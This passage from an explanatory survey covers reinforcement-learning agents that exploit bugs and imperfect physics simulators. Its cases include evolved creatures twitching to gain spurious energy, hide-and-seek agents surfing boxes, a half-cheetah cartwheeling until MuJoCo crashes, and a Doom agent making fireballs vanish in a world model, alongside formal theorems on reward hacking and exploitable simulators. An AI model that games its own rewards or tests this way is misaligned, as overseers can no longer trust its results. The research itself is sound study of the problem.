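Giving a reward only at the end of a battle may even have encouraged the exploit. Such a reward gives little guidance on the skilled unit control and coordination that agents need to win, while running off the edge takes only a few moves in one direction. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* also lets an agent attack only enemies within a fixed shooting range, partly so that it can't rely on the game's own command for advancing on a distant enemy and attacking. The built-in program didn't have this restriction,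 so by leaving the area the agents regained the sort of help that the designers had tried to remove.

### Using agents to find bugs

A program that exploits every fault it comes across is useful to a games studio, because players will find the faults anyway and it is cheaper to find them before the game goes on sale.

Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea at the games publisher Electronic Arts (EA). They built a small level with several goals and removed one wall's collision mesh, the invisible surface that stops characters from walking through an object. The wall still looked solid, but agents could walk through it. The agents moved as a human player would with a game controller. They gained reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away, so going back and forth earned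 them nothing.

For comparison, the researchers used the kind of scripted agent that studios normally use for testing. It follows a navigation mesh, a map of walkable routes that developers prepare in advance. The map had no route through the wall, so the scripted agent never tried one. The learning agents spread out over the whole level early in training, and by the end they were walking through the wall to reach the goals faster.

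In a second level, the researchers added five places where a character would get stuck. Such places are often in corners that nobody expects players to reach, so navigation maps rarely cover them. The researchers plotted where the agents were when each episode timed out, and all five places were easy to see.

Four computers ran the games and a fifth did the training. Together they averaged 30,000 game actions per second, which Bergdahl and colleagues compare to 3,000 people playing at once. The researchers had planted the faults themselves, in small levels built for the purpose, so the experiment shows that agents can find faults of this kind but not what share of the faults in a finished game they would find. The researchers recommend using learning agents alongside scripts, and EA seems to have followed that advice. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the company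 used reinforcement learning for difficult navigation in Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space and kept scripted bots for the rest.

The tendency that makes agents useful for testing also limits them, because once an agent has found the hole in the wall, it goes through it every time and stops looking. In the same level, the agents covered the most ground early on, when they were still bad at the game. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) argues more generally that agents trained to win may not be the best at finding bugs. Training that rewards exploration instead can break down in a game with enough bugs.

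*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes work at EA on the ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers spend hours looking for ways to beat the computer-controlled goalie too easily, and they have to start again whenever developers change the game. The researchers trained an agent to score against the goalie using actions available on an ordinary controller. They let it act only on every fifth frame and smoothed its stick movements so that it couldn't rely on reflexes no human has.

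They first ran the training 20 times with different random starting points. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left side of the goal and eleven with a backhand from the right. More runs would probably have found the same two shots. A developer would have had to fix the goalie's weakness against both before the agent could find a third.

Instead, the researchers changed the reward. After each run, they recorded the type of shot the agent had settled on and its average position. In later runs, the agent got no reward for a goal with the same type of shot from within two metres of that position. In ten rounds, which took 14 hours on a single computer, the agent found the two familiar shots and eight others.

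When the researchers showed the results of their first attempt to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The researchers were using an old version of the game that still contained them. The matches are good evidence that the agents find exploits testers care about, but not that they find ones testers miss. The agent did surprise the researchers by learning to score without taking a shot. This at first caused a bug in their own program, which described each strategy by its shot.

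A person still has to look at the results. The reward measures only whether a strategy scores goals, and one that does may be an exploit or just good hockey. Fuchs and colleagues say that exploits are too varied to define before someone has seen them, so their agents produce a list of candidates and human experts make the final decision.

Another approach is to tell the agent which part of the program to test. Visiting every place in a game doesn't run all of its code, because the same situation can call different functions depending on what the player does. *CA2* (Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues, 2026), a project of the games company Ubisoft and McGill University, showed agents which functions the game was running and asked them to reach a particular one. In two small games, these agents reached their targets more often than agents without that information. But the researchers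 trained them on recordings of human testers, 300 for one game and 200 for the other, because running a game engine with this monitoring is too slow for learning by trial and error. The agents therefore could not try anything during training that no tester had done.

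## Errors in simulated physics that agents turned into movement

A careful programmer could have prevented the bugs in Q*bert and in the Minecraft reward code. A physics engine makes some errors even when its code does what its programmers intended, because it computes continuous motion in separate steps. At each step, usually a few thousandths or hundredths of a second of simulated time, a simple engine does the following:

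1. It adds up the forces on each body, including gravity, contact with other bodies and the agent's own motors.
2. It uses the forces to update each body's velocity, and the velocity to update its position.
3. It checks which bodies now overlap and computes a push to separate them.

The simplest physics engines treat forces and velocities as constant during each time step. In reality they change continuously, so each step introduces a small error. Many agents are rewarded for moving fast or far, and an error that adds energy helps them do so.

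### How a time step adds energy

A weight on a frictionless spring ought to swing back and forth for ever with the same total energy. Let x be its distance from the resting point and v its velocity. The number ω (omega) measures how fast it swings, and h is the length of a time step. The simplest method, explicit Euler integration, computes the new values from the old ones:

new x = x + h · v

new v = v − h · ω² · x

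For a weight of one kilogram, the energy is ½(v² + ω²x²). When the new x and v go into this formula, the terms that contain x · v cancel, which leaves

new energy = (1 + ω²h²) × old energy

The factor is greater than 1 for any step size, so the weight gains energy at every step. With ω = 10 per second and h = 0.01 second, it gains 1 percent per step. After 100 steps, or one second, it has 2.7 times its initial energy.

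Halving the time step cuts the growth to about 1.65-fold per second. With the original step, the growth is about 50-fold per second for a spring that swings twice as fast, so rapid shaking produces far more spurious energy than slow movement does.

The computer graphics researcher Karl Sims ran into this problem in the early 1990s. He evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that set the force at each joint. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. Some swimming creatures then evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Like a frictionless spring, a twitching limb moves back and forth, and the Euler method's errors grow fastest when that motion is rapid.

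The simulator Sims published in 1994 used a more accurate method, which computes the forces several times within each step, estimates the error and shortens the step if the error is too large. A much simpler change is enough for the spring. If the engine updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position, the energy rises and falls a little during each swing but does not keep growing. At the settings above, it stays within about 10 percent of its starting value. After the repairs, Sims's creatures evolved ways of swimming that obeyed the simulated physics, such as paddling with four flippers.

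### Collisions that the engine notices late

Another error arises because a simple engine checks for collisions only at the end of each step. An object moving at 10 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in a step of 0.01 second. Suppose a small pellet is 2 centimetres in front of a 5-centimetre wall at one check. At the next check it is 3 centimetres beyond the wall, and the engine has registered no collision. If the pellet started from random distances, it would pass through about half the time. An object more than 5 centimetres long would always overlap the wall in at least one check. Engines can avoid the problem by taking shorter steps or by testing the whole path between two positions, but both need more computing time.

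When the engine does detect a collision, the object is already partly inside the wall or floor. Many engines then push it out with a force that grows with the overlap, as if the surface were a stiff spring. This push can give the object more energy than it had before the collision.

Take a one-kilogram ball that falls from a height of 20 centimetres. It reaches the floor at about 2 metres per second, with 2 joules of energy. At that speed it moves 2 centimetres per step, so in the worst case it goes from just above the floor to 2 centimetres below the surface before any force has slowed it down. If the floor has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, an overlap of 2 centimetres (0.02 metres) stores

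½ × 10,000 × 0.02² = 2 joules

A real ball would have used its own energy to press that far into the floor. The simulated ball still has its original 2 joules and gains another 2 from the floor. Even if the engine computed everything exactly from then on, the ball would rise about 40 centimetres, twice the height it fell from.

Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered both errors at once when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set its time step by the number of cells, using longer steps for robots with fewer cells. According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between checks, and the simulator pushed them back up, making the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

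Because the body's design determined the time step, the search could make the physics less accurate by making the body smaller. The researchers raised the minimum size, changed how the time step was calculated and added damping where robots touched the ground. Lehman and colleagues mention no further exploit after these changes.

Sims's creatures also exploited a bug in the collision code. When he selected them for jumping, some evolved to knock the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that made the code throw them into the air. This seems to have been an ordinary programming mistake, unlike the extra bounce of the ball, which follows from the method itself. After Sims fixed it, the creatures evolved jumps that obeyed the laws of physics. His web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* still has a video of "bloopers" in which creatures cheat in ways he had not expected.

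Fixing one bug can also lead the search to exploit another. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, and the next search returned excellent results that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

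In the video game NERO, players train robots by evolution, and the robots kept evolving a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls. The cause was a little-known bug in the game engine. After the developers dealt with it, the robots walked around the walls.

### Numbers too large to store

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. An incoming aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums that hold the cable back. Good solutions stop the aircraft with little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

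Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the search algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Lehman and colleagues explain that the solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, much as a five-digit mileage counter goes from 99,999 to 0. The simulator then calculated zero stress and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.

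Lehman and colleagues don't explain how Feldt repaired the calculation, but they report that the episode led him to propose using evolution to test software. The games studios described in the previous section tried something similar about twenty years later.

In the number format that most engines use today, a result that is too large becomes a special value for infinity, which tends to spread through later calculations until the simulation fails. An agent caused this in MuJoCo, a physics engine that many researchers use to compare learning algorithms. The agent controlled the half-cheetah, a flat, two-legged figure with six motorised joints that earns reward for moving forward quickly.

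In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) asked whether a computer could choose an algorithm's settings better than human experts. Their agents learned to predict how a simulated body would respond to each action and used those predictions to plan. The settings included how far ahead to plan and how much to adjust the network after each error.

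One of the tuning methods trained a group of agents with different settings. At regular intervals it replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then changed the copies' settings slightly. Some of the resulting agents learned to make the half-cheetah cartwheel. In a blog post about the same work, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain that a stumble can turn into a successful cartwheel, and that cartwheels in a row build up far more speed than running.

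The five best agents averaged a total reward of around 50,000 per episode, which the researchers described as about a tenfold improvement over hand-chosen settings. In some runs, the agent moved so fast that MuJoCo reported an unstable simulation and crashed with an overflow error. The researchers ended each learning curve once a third of the group had broken the simulator.

An episode lasted 1,000 actions, so a total reward of 50,000 means an average of 50 per action. In the standard version of the task, that corresponds to a speed of about 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour. The engine in that version advances in steps of 0.01 second. A body about a metre across, rolling at that speed, turns nearly 60 degrees per step, so the engine computes only about six positions per full turn.

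Errors of the kind described above could easily matter at that point. But cartwheeling breaks no physical law, and the engine may have simulated it accurately at lower speeds. Rerunning the agents with a much shorter time step would show how much of their speed came from the engine's errors.

The tenfold figure also reflects more than better running. Another version of the tuning method returned agents to an earlier state when their scores dropped. This removed any agent that began to stumble, so none learned to roll. They became fast runners and mostly scored around 10,000. Much of the remaining gain therefore came from a different gait, and possibly from the engine's errors. Returning agents to an earlier state happened to block an exploit, but it would also have blocked any legitimate improvement that began with a fall.

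Lambert and colleagues argued that the best algorithms had come close to the limit of realistic behaviour on these tests, and that the field needed new simulators and tasks. They did not propose a patch for the half-cheetah. Nathan Lambert later described such cases in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* as over-optimisation, in which agents turn odd features of a simulator into powerful behaviour. The half-cheetah fits that description well, since the same algorithm with its usual settings had simply learned to run.

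### Surfing on boxes

Shortening the time step would not remove every strange movement, because some come from rules that the designers wrote. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example, in which OpenAI researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a MuJoCo world with movable boxes, ramps, walls and rooms. The hiders earned +1 at each moment no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place.

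Neither team got any reward for using objects, but each learned to answer the other's strategy:

| Training games played | New strategy |
| --- | --- |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers push ramps up to the shelters and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
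| About 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Riding a box, which they called surfing, works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and it can do so whether or not it is touching the ground. If it stands on a box and holds on to it, the force moves both of them. A person who tried this on a real box would get nowhere, because the push of their feet against the box would cancel the pull of their hands. The simulated force acts on the agent without an opposite force on anything else. MuJoCo computed the result correctly, and a shorter time step would not have changed it.

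Baker and colleagues could have prevented surfing with a simple fix, allowing the force only when an agent touches the ground. They kept the rule and counted surfing as one of six stages of learning. The hiders learned to stop it by locking the boxes, although teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. The researchers report no new strategy from the seekers after that.

The agents also found real faults in the engine. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to MuJoCo's contact physics. Steady pressure may have forced the ramp deeper into the wall until the engine pushed it out on the far side. This is more likely than the engine missing the wall between two checks, because ramps move slowly. Thicker walls, stiffer contacts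 or shorter time steps would normally help keep objects from being forced through.

Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that seekers found they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

### Falling over as a way to travel

Some exploits that look like engine errors follow correct physics. When Sims first tried to evolve creatures that walked, he scored them by their average speed over ground in ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and stiff, and they fell over instead of walking. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, and falling turns it into speed. Some creatures even somersaulted at the end to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle on the ground before scoring began.

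Peter Krcah had a similar problem when he evolved creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most learned to jump, but some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. To fix this, he scored them instead on how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. According to Lehman and colleagues, the scores were nearly ten times better than before, and Krcah discovered the reason only when he watched the creatures move.

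In these cases the engine simulated the physics correctly, but the score was a poor measure of walking or jumping. A more accurate engine would have made no difference, because a real pole stood on end also falls over, and its tip also moves fast.

The humanoid that glides on its hips, from the first section, is another such case. A fall check normally ends such an episode, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Suppose a robot walks well for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes on the ground. The algorithm scores each action by the reward that follows it, so the penalties for thrashing make the good steps look worse than they were. Ending the episode at the fall keeps those penalties out of the calculation.

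Batra and colleagues, who trained the humanoid, deliberately removed the check because they wanted to find as many gaits as possible. They sorted the gaits by the share of time that each foot spent on the ground. The humanoid brought the share for each foot close to zero, which had seemed impossible for a walker, by gliding on its hips with its torso and hands in the air.

Dharna and colleagues list this as an exploit of a weakness in the environment, next to the hide-and-seek cases. That makes sense if the task is to walk upright, in which case restoring the fall check would fix it. But nothing in their account suggests an error in the engine, and Batra and colleagues had asked for gaits of any sort, so for them it was a discovery. How easily the humanoid glides does depend on the simulated friction between its hips and the ground, and an engine can model that friction incorrectly.

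### Contact in the engines of 2025 and 2026

The engines researchers use now no longer have many of the faults in Sims's simulator, but they still handle contact imperfectly. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two engines that most robot benchmarks rely on. MuJoCo makes contacts slightly soft, so an overlap between bodies disappears over several steps. PhysX, from the chip company Nvidia, treats surfaces as hard and pushes overlapping bodies apart within a single step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. Removing a 21.5-millimetre overlap in one 4-millisecond step takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

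In one test on a robot benchmark, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the robot. On five tasks involving thin-walled containers, one policy failed 44 times, and 40 of those failures included a similar jump. The jumps also occurred in the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations.

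PhysX launched the can because it wrongly detected an overlap. In 35 such episodes that the researchers traced, the two pieces it treated as overlapping were typically 15 millimetres apart. The engine uses triangles to calculate the distance between two shapes, and it ignores any triangle too small to be reliable. In the version the benchmark used, the limit works out to about 1.7 square centimetres. The small pieces of a thin basket wall could fall below that limit, and the distance calculation then went wrong. A later version of PhysX lowered the limit to about 0.06 square millimetres. With that change, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before, and no object flew out.

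So this fault was a bug, which the developers had already fixed in a newer version. Separately, the researchers measured how violently an engine reacts to an overlap, real or false. They put the can in the basket without a robot, in 300 slightly different positions, and tried several settings. They counted a can as thrown if it reached at least 1 metre per second and ended up at least 4 centimetres away.

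| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed (m/s) | Distance (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhysX, benchmark's settings | 91% | 8.8 | 155 |
| PhysX, more rounds of calculation per step | 90% | 16.8 | 200 |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.4 | 10 |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts | 42% | 2.0 | 3.8 |

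Extra rounds of calculation, which users normally add to make contacts more accurate, nearly doubled the exit speed here. A strict speed limit stopped the throws. But when the researchers reran the policy with a speed limit in force throughout, its success rate on another basket task fell from 87.5 to 50 percent, probably because the limit interfered with contacts that the task needed.

The audit is strong evidence that current engines still create energy from nothing at contacts, but it isn't evidence that agents exploit this fault, because here it mostly hindered the robot. The policy did succeed in 19 episodes where the fault occurred, mostly in the can task, where the can sometimes landed back in the basket.

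*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that reinforcement learning can favour policies that exploit simulator faults such as overlapping bodies, false pushes from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. The faults an agent can find depend on the simulator's time step, collision shapes, numerical precision and contact softness.

Faster simulators also give agents more chances to find these errors. Isaac Gym, which runs both the physics and the training on the same GPU, is reportedly 100 to 1,000 times faster than set-ups that run the simulation on a CPU.

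Better methods exist, such as Rigid IPC, which guarantees that no step ends with two bodies inside each other. Zhou and colleagues note that neither PhysX nor MuJoCo has this guarantee. In a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, they also found objects that started out inside the surface supporting them, and in one that runs on PhysX, they found objects that stuck to an open gripper.

Soft contacts avoid the violent throws but introduce another error. According to *Physical AI*, a part that has to fit tightly into a hole can slide into place in a soft simulator even though the real part would jam. An agent could learn to rely on this without doing anything that looked odd on the screen, and people would discover the mistake only when a real robot tried the same movement.

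## When the simulator differs from the world it stands for

An agent that triggers a bug in Q*bert scores the points, because the game is the whole task. When a robot is trained in a physics simulator, the simulation is only practice for a physical task, such as fitting a part into a hole, so exploiting a bug in the simulator gains nothing outside it.

Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy does well in a simulator through behaviour that would fail in the real world. It also happens when the simulator is learned rather than programmed by hand. A world model is a neural network that has learned to predict what an environment does next, and an agent trained on its predictions can exploit the ones that are wrong.

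### The monsters that did not fire

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, worked with a task from the shooting game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player tries to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, which takes about a minute. The agent did all its practice outside the game:

1. The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play.
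2. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the player's action. It also predicted whether the player would die.
4. An evolutionary search adjusted the 1,088 weights of a small controller so that it survived as long as possible inside the world model.
5. The researchers then ran the controller in the real game.

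In early experiments, the agent learned to move so that, in some episodes, the monsters never fired. If a fireball began to form, the agent made it vanish by moving a certain way. Nothing like this is possible in the real game. The agent had steered the world model into situations unlike its training data, where the model's predictions were wrong. The controller also received the world model's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

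They made such tricks harder by adding randomness. Their world model gives probabilities to several possible developments, such as a monster firing or holding its fire, and then draws one. A setting called the temperature controls the draw. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the likeliest development, and at a higher one it picks unlikely developments more often. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 episodes of the real game:

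| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers from the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Calling this cheating is a stretch, since almost any behaviour would have earned a near-perfect score. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of an exploit, because the agent had to find a particular way of moving.

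At a temperature of 1.15, the world model was harder than the game. Fireballs moved unpredictably, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. The controller then did better in the game than it had in training. Raising the temperature further lowered the average score in the game but made the results steadier, reducing the standard deviation from 556 steps to 139. Scores in the world model fell as the temperature rose, so the researchers could not have used them to pick the best temperature. They had to test in the real game, which was easy because it was also a program.

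### Policies in the opposite order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of this kind of failure. Let J(π) be the total discounted reward that a policy π earns on average. Two versions of an environment's dynamics, T and T′, are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) under T, but J(π′) > J(π) under T′

Suppose a simulated robot can travel 10 metres by hooking its legs together and sliding, or 6 metres by walking. On a real floor, it would travel 5 metres by walking and would not move at all by sliding. The simulator is exploitable because the method that takes the robot farthest in simulation is not the one that takes it farthest on a real floor. A simulator that doubled every real distance would be badly wrong but not exploitable, because walking would still take the robot farther than sliding.

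The definition follows an earlier one for rewards. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if, in the same environment, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a person wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values each room equally. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot earns 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the person would prefer the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can happen. The robot may still neglect the kitchen, but it never earns more for a result that the person likes less.

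Both definitions are strict. A single pair of policies is enough, even if the difference is tiny and no agent would ever learn either policy. Skalse and colleagues justify this by noting that training outcomes are hard to predict. One of their examples is the half-cheetah that learned to cartwheel until it crashed its simulator.

### Why almost every imperfect simulator is exploitable

The main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concerns environments with a finite number of states and actions. Any two versions of the dynamics are exploitable if they meet these conditions:

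- Under each version, some policies earn more than others.
- The two versions do not put all the policies in the same order.
- The set of policies includes a region where every action probability can shift slightly in any direction.

The last condition holds for the set of all policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state, the set of policies that score within a small margin of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action. The theorem therefore still applies when a designer considers only good policies.

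The proof compares slopes, meaning how much a small change in the policy changes the score in the simulator and in the world. Suppose a robot takes long steps on flat ground with some probability and slows down before a turn with some other probability. Taking long steps slightly more often adds 3 points in the simulator and 1 in the world. Slowing down slightly more often adds 1 point in the simulator and 3 in the world. If the robot takes long steps more often and slows down less often, by the same small amounts, it gains 3 − 1 = 2 points in the simulator and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in the world. The new policy therefore ranks above the old one in the simulator and below it in the world.

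The same construction works at any policy where the simulator and the world have different directions of steepest improvement. It fails only if the two directions match throughout the region, so that any small change that helps in the simulator also helps in the world. The hard part of the proof is showing that agreement in one small region implies agreement about every policy, which the second condition rules out. The implication holds because a policy's total reward is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the values of such a function in a small region determine its values everywhere else.

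The argument uses only total rewards, so it also covers reward hacking, for which Skalse and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result. They also proved that if a designer allows only a finite list of policies, some useful proxy is always unhackable (apart from a degenerate case that the 2026 paper corrects). Simulators have no such guarantee. The counterexample has three policies: one earns the reward at every step, one never earns it, and one always falls in between, whatever the dynamics. This is less worrying than it sounds, since no safe simulator can rank these policies differently only because every simulator ranks them correctly.

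The two kinds of failure are also related because whenever a simulator is exploitable, a hackable pair of rewards exists. If one policy scores higher in the simulator and another scores higher in the world, we can run both in the world and count how often each takes each action in each state. We can then define a new reward that is positive for whatever the first policy does more often and negative for whatever it does less often. Under this reward, the first policy scores higher in the world too, although it scores lower there under the original reward. For the sliding robot, the new reward would be positive for hooking its legs together. The proof doesn't show that any designer would write such a reward.

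A pair of reward functions can be hackable even when no error in the simulator's dynamics could change how either one ranks policies. For example, one might reward pressing a red button and the other pressing a blue one, wherever the agent is. The two functions rank the policies "always red" and "always blue" in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. But each press brings the same reward whatever happens next, so an error in the dynamics could not change either ranking.

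### How far ahead a simulator is safe

A small reversal may not matter, so the paper also defines a tolerance ε (epsilon). The simulator and the world are ε-exploitable only if the leading policy is ahead by more than ε in each. If every step earns between 0 and 1, this is impossible as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, it is 100. The error δ (delta) measures how much the probabilities of the possible next states differ between the simulator and the world. If δ is 0.01, then for any state and action, moving at most 1 percent of the probability would make the two agree.

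If the tolerance is 1, which is the most an agent can earn in one step, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ. Cutting the error δ a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, then extends the allowed horizon only about tenfold, from 11 steps to 101.

A robot with two gaits shows where the 11 comes from. It earns 1 point for each step it stays upright and nothing after a fall. In the simulator, gait A is perfectly safe, and gait B makes the robot fall with a probability of 1 percent per step. In the world, the risks are the other way round. With a horizon of 11, the safe gait is worth 11 points and the risky one is worth

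11 / (1 + 10 × 0.01) = 10

Each gait leads by exactly 1 point in one of the two environments. At a longer horizon, the lead would exceed the tolerance. The paper proves that no pair of environments with the same error and horizon can produce a larger reversal.

A fixed tolerance of 1 becomes stricter as the horizon grows, falling from 9 percent of the maximum total at 11 steps to 1 percent at 101. With a horizon of 100, a designer who could accept a reversal of 10 percent would need an error of about 0.001.

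The theorem is of little use to an engineer with a real robot. It assumes a finite number of states, but a joint can take any angle in a range. It also uses the largest error in any state, even one the robot never reaches, and counts a small miss as much as a large one. If a simulator without randomness puts a foot a tenth of a millimetre from where it would really land, and the robot's states are fine enough to distinguish the two positions, then δ is 1 and the formula allows two steps. Yet *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes drones that trained in simulation and beat human champions in real races.

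The formula's upper limit on reversals is well above the actual maximum, even in small examples that fit its assumptions. In the paper's two exploitable cases, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35 points, while the formula's limits were 8.79 and 8.52.

### Better predictions and worse walking

The theory suggests that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good policies. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested this on a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh rebuilt the network, trained policies inside several versions of it, and ran those policies in a separate model of the robot in the MuJoCo physics engine.

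A policy trained in the original developers' version of the simulator fell in 10 percent of the test episodes. Policies from three rebuilt versions fell in every episode, although they had earned rewards of 3.8 to 5.1 in training, compared with 2.1 for the first policy. The rebuilt versions had learned from 200 seconds of recorded walking that included no falls, and the robot almost never fell in the episodes they simulated. The failed policies also moved the robot into states far from anything in the recording, where the network's predictions were unreliable.

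Singh then generated 6 million steps of new data, which did include failures, and trained new simulators from scratch. To discourage exploits, each simulator contained five predictors and subtracted reward when they disagreed. In one simulator, the agent learned to end each episode immediately, because the penalty for disagreement was larger than the reward for walking. Its imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh attributes part of the problem to mistakes in how these simulators were trained.

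In the last experiment, Singh took the developers' version, which did produce walking policies, and trained it a little further on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 resulting copies predicted that model's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them, including the three with the lowest error, no longer produced policies that walked.

The most useful check was to take a policy already known to walk and see how well it did in each simulator. This check may not work as well elsewhere, because all 18 copies came from one original and a team building its first simulator may not have such a policy. Singh used no hardware either, and the "world" in these experiments was a second simulator.

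### Where the reality gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulator and the world, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a policy does in each. A policy can work on a real robot despite a large reality gap if it doesn't depend on the things that differ.

Contact is an important source of error, but there are many others. Simulated robots usually have perfectly rigid limbs, while real ones bend and vibrate. A real battery loses voltage under load, so the motors are weakest when the policy drives them hardest. Motors respond late, and their manufacturers often add filters that the robot's users can't inspect. Errors in cameras and other sensors depend on light, temperature and movement, but many simulators add the same simple noise everywhere. Messages between a robot's computers can also arrive late or get lost.

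Engineers can reduce the gap between the simulator and the real robot by measuring the robot and adjusting the simulator to match. If the simulator's equations are too simple to match the measurements, they can train a neural network to correct its output. Both methods need data from the real robot, and neither makes the simulator exact.

### Domain randomisation

Engineers can also train a policy to tolerate the errors that remain. One way is to add noise to the robot's sensor readings and commands, so that the policy can't depend on exact values. Domain randomisation goes further and varies the simulator itself:

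1. The engineers list the properties they are unsure about, such as mass, friction, delays, lighting and the position of the camera.
2. They choose a range for each property, often around their best estimate.
3. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random value from each range.
4. The agent goes through the episode without knowing the values, and the learning algorithm updates the policy as usual.
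5. The engineers test the finished policy on the real robot. If it fails, they may change the ranges and train again.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues used the method for vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network to locate objects in simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it then located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that, with enough variety in training, the real world would look to the network like another variation.

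Varying the friction in a simulator from one episode to the next can defeat an exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sliding trick earns 100 points when the friction lies within a narrow band and nothing otherwise, while walking earns 40 points at any friction. If the friction is fixed inside the band, the trick earns more than walking. If the friction varies and falls inside the band in 5 percent of episodes, the trick averages 5 points, far fewer than walking.

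Some policies have a memory, which lets them work out the friction from how the robot responds and adjust to it. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) reports that these policies coped with more variation and did better on the real robot than policies without memory. But in principle, such a policy could also learn to recognise the episodes in which a trick works.

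Randomisation does not prevent an exploit that works at every setting. Varying the friction or the weight of the boxes, for example, would not have stopped the hide-and-seek agents from riding on them. *Physical AI* similarly notes that versions of the method that adjust the ranges automatically adapt only to the properties somebody chose to vary.

The method also works for learned simulators. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) describes training an agent against many versions of a world model, in the hope that a policy that works in all of them will also work in the real environment. Raising the temperature in the Doom experiment had a similar purpose, but it added randomness to a single model.

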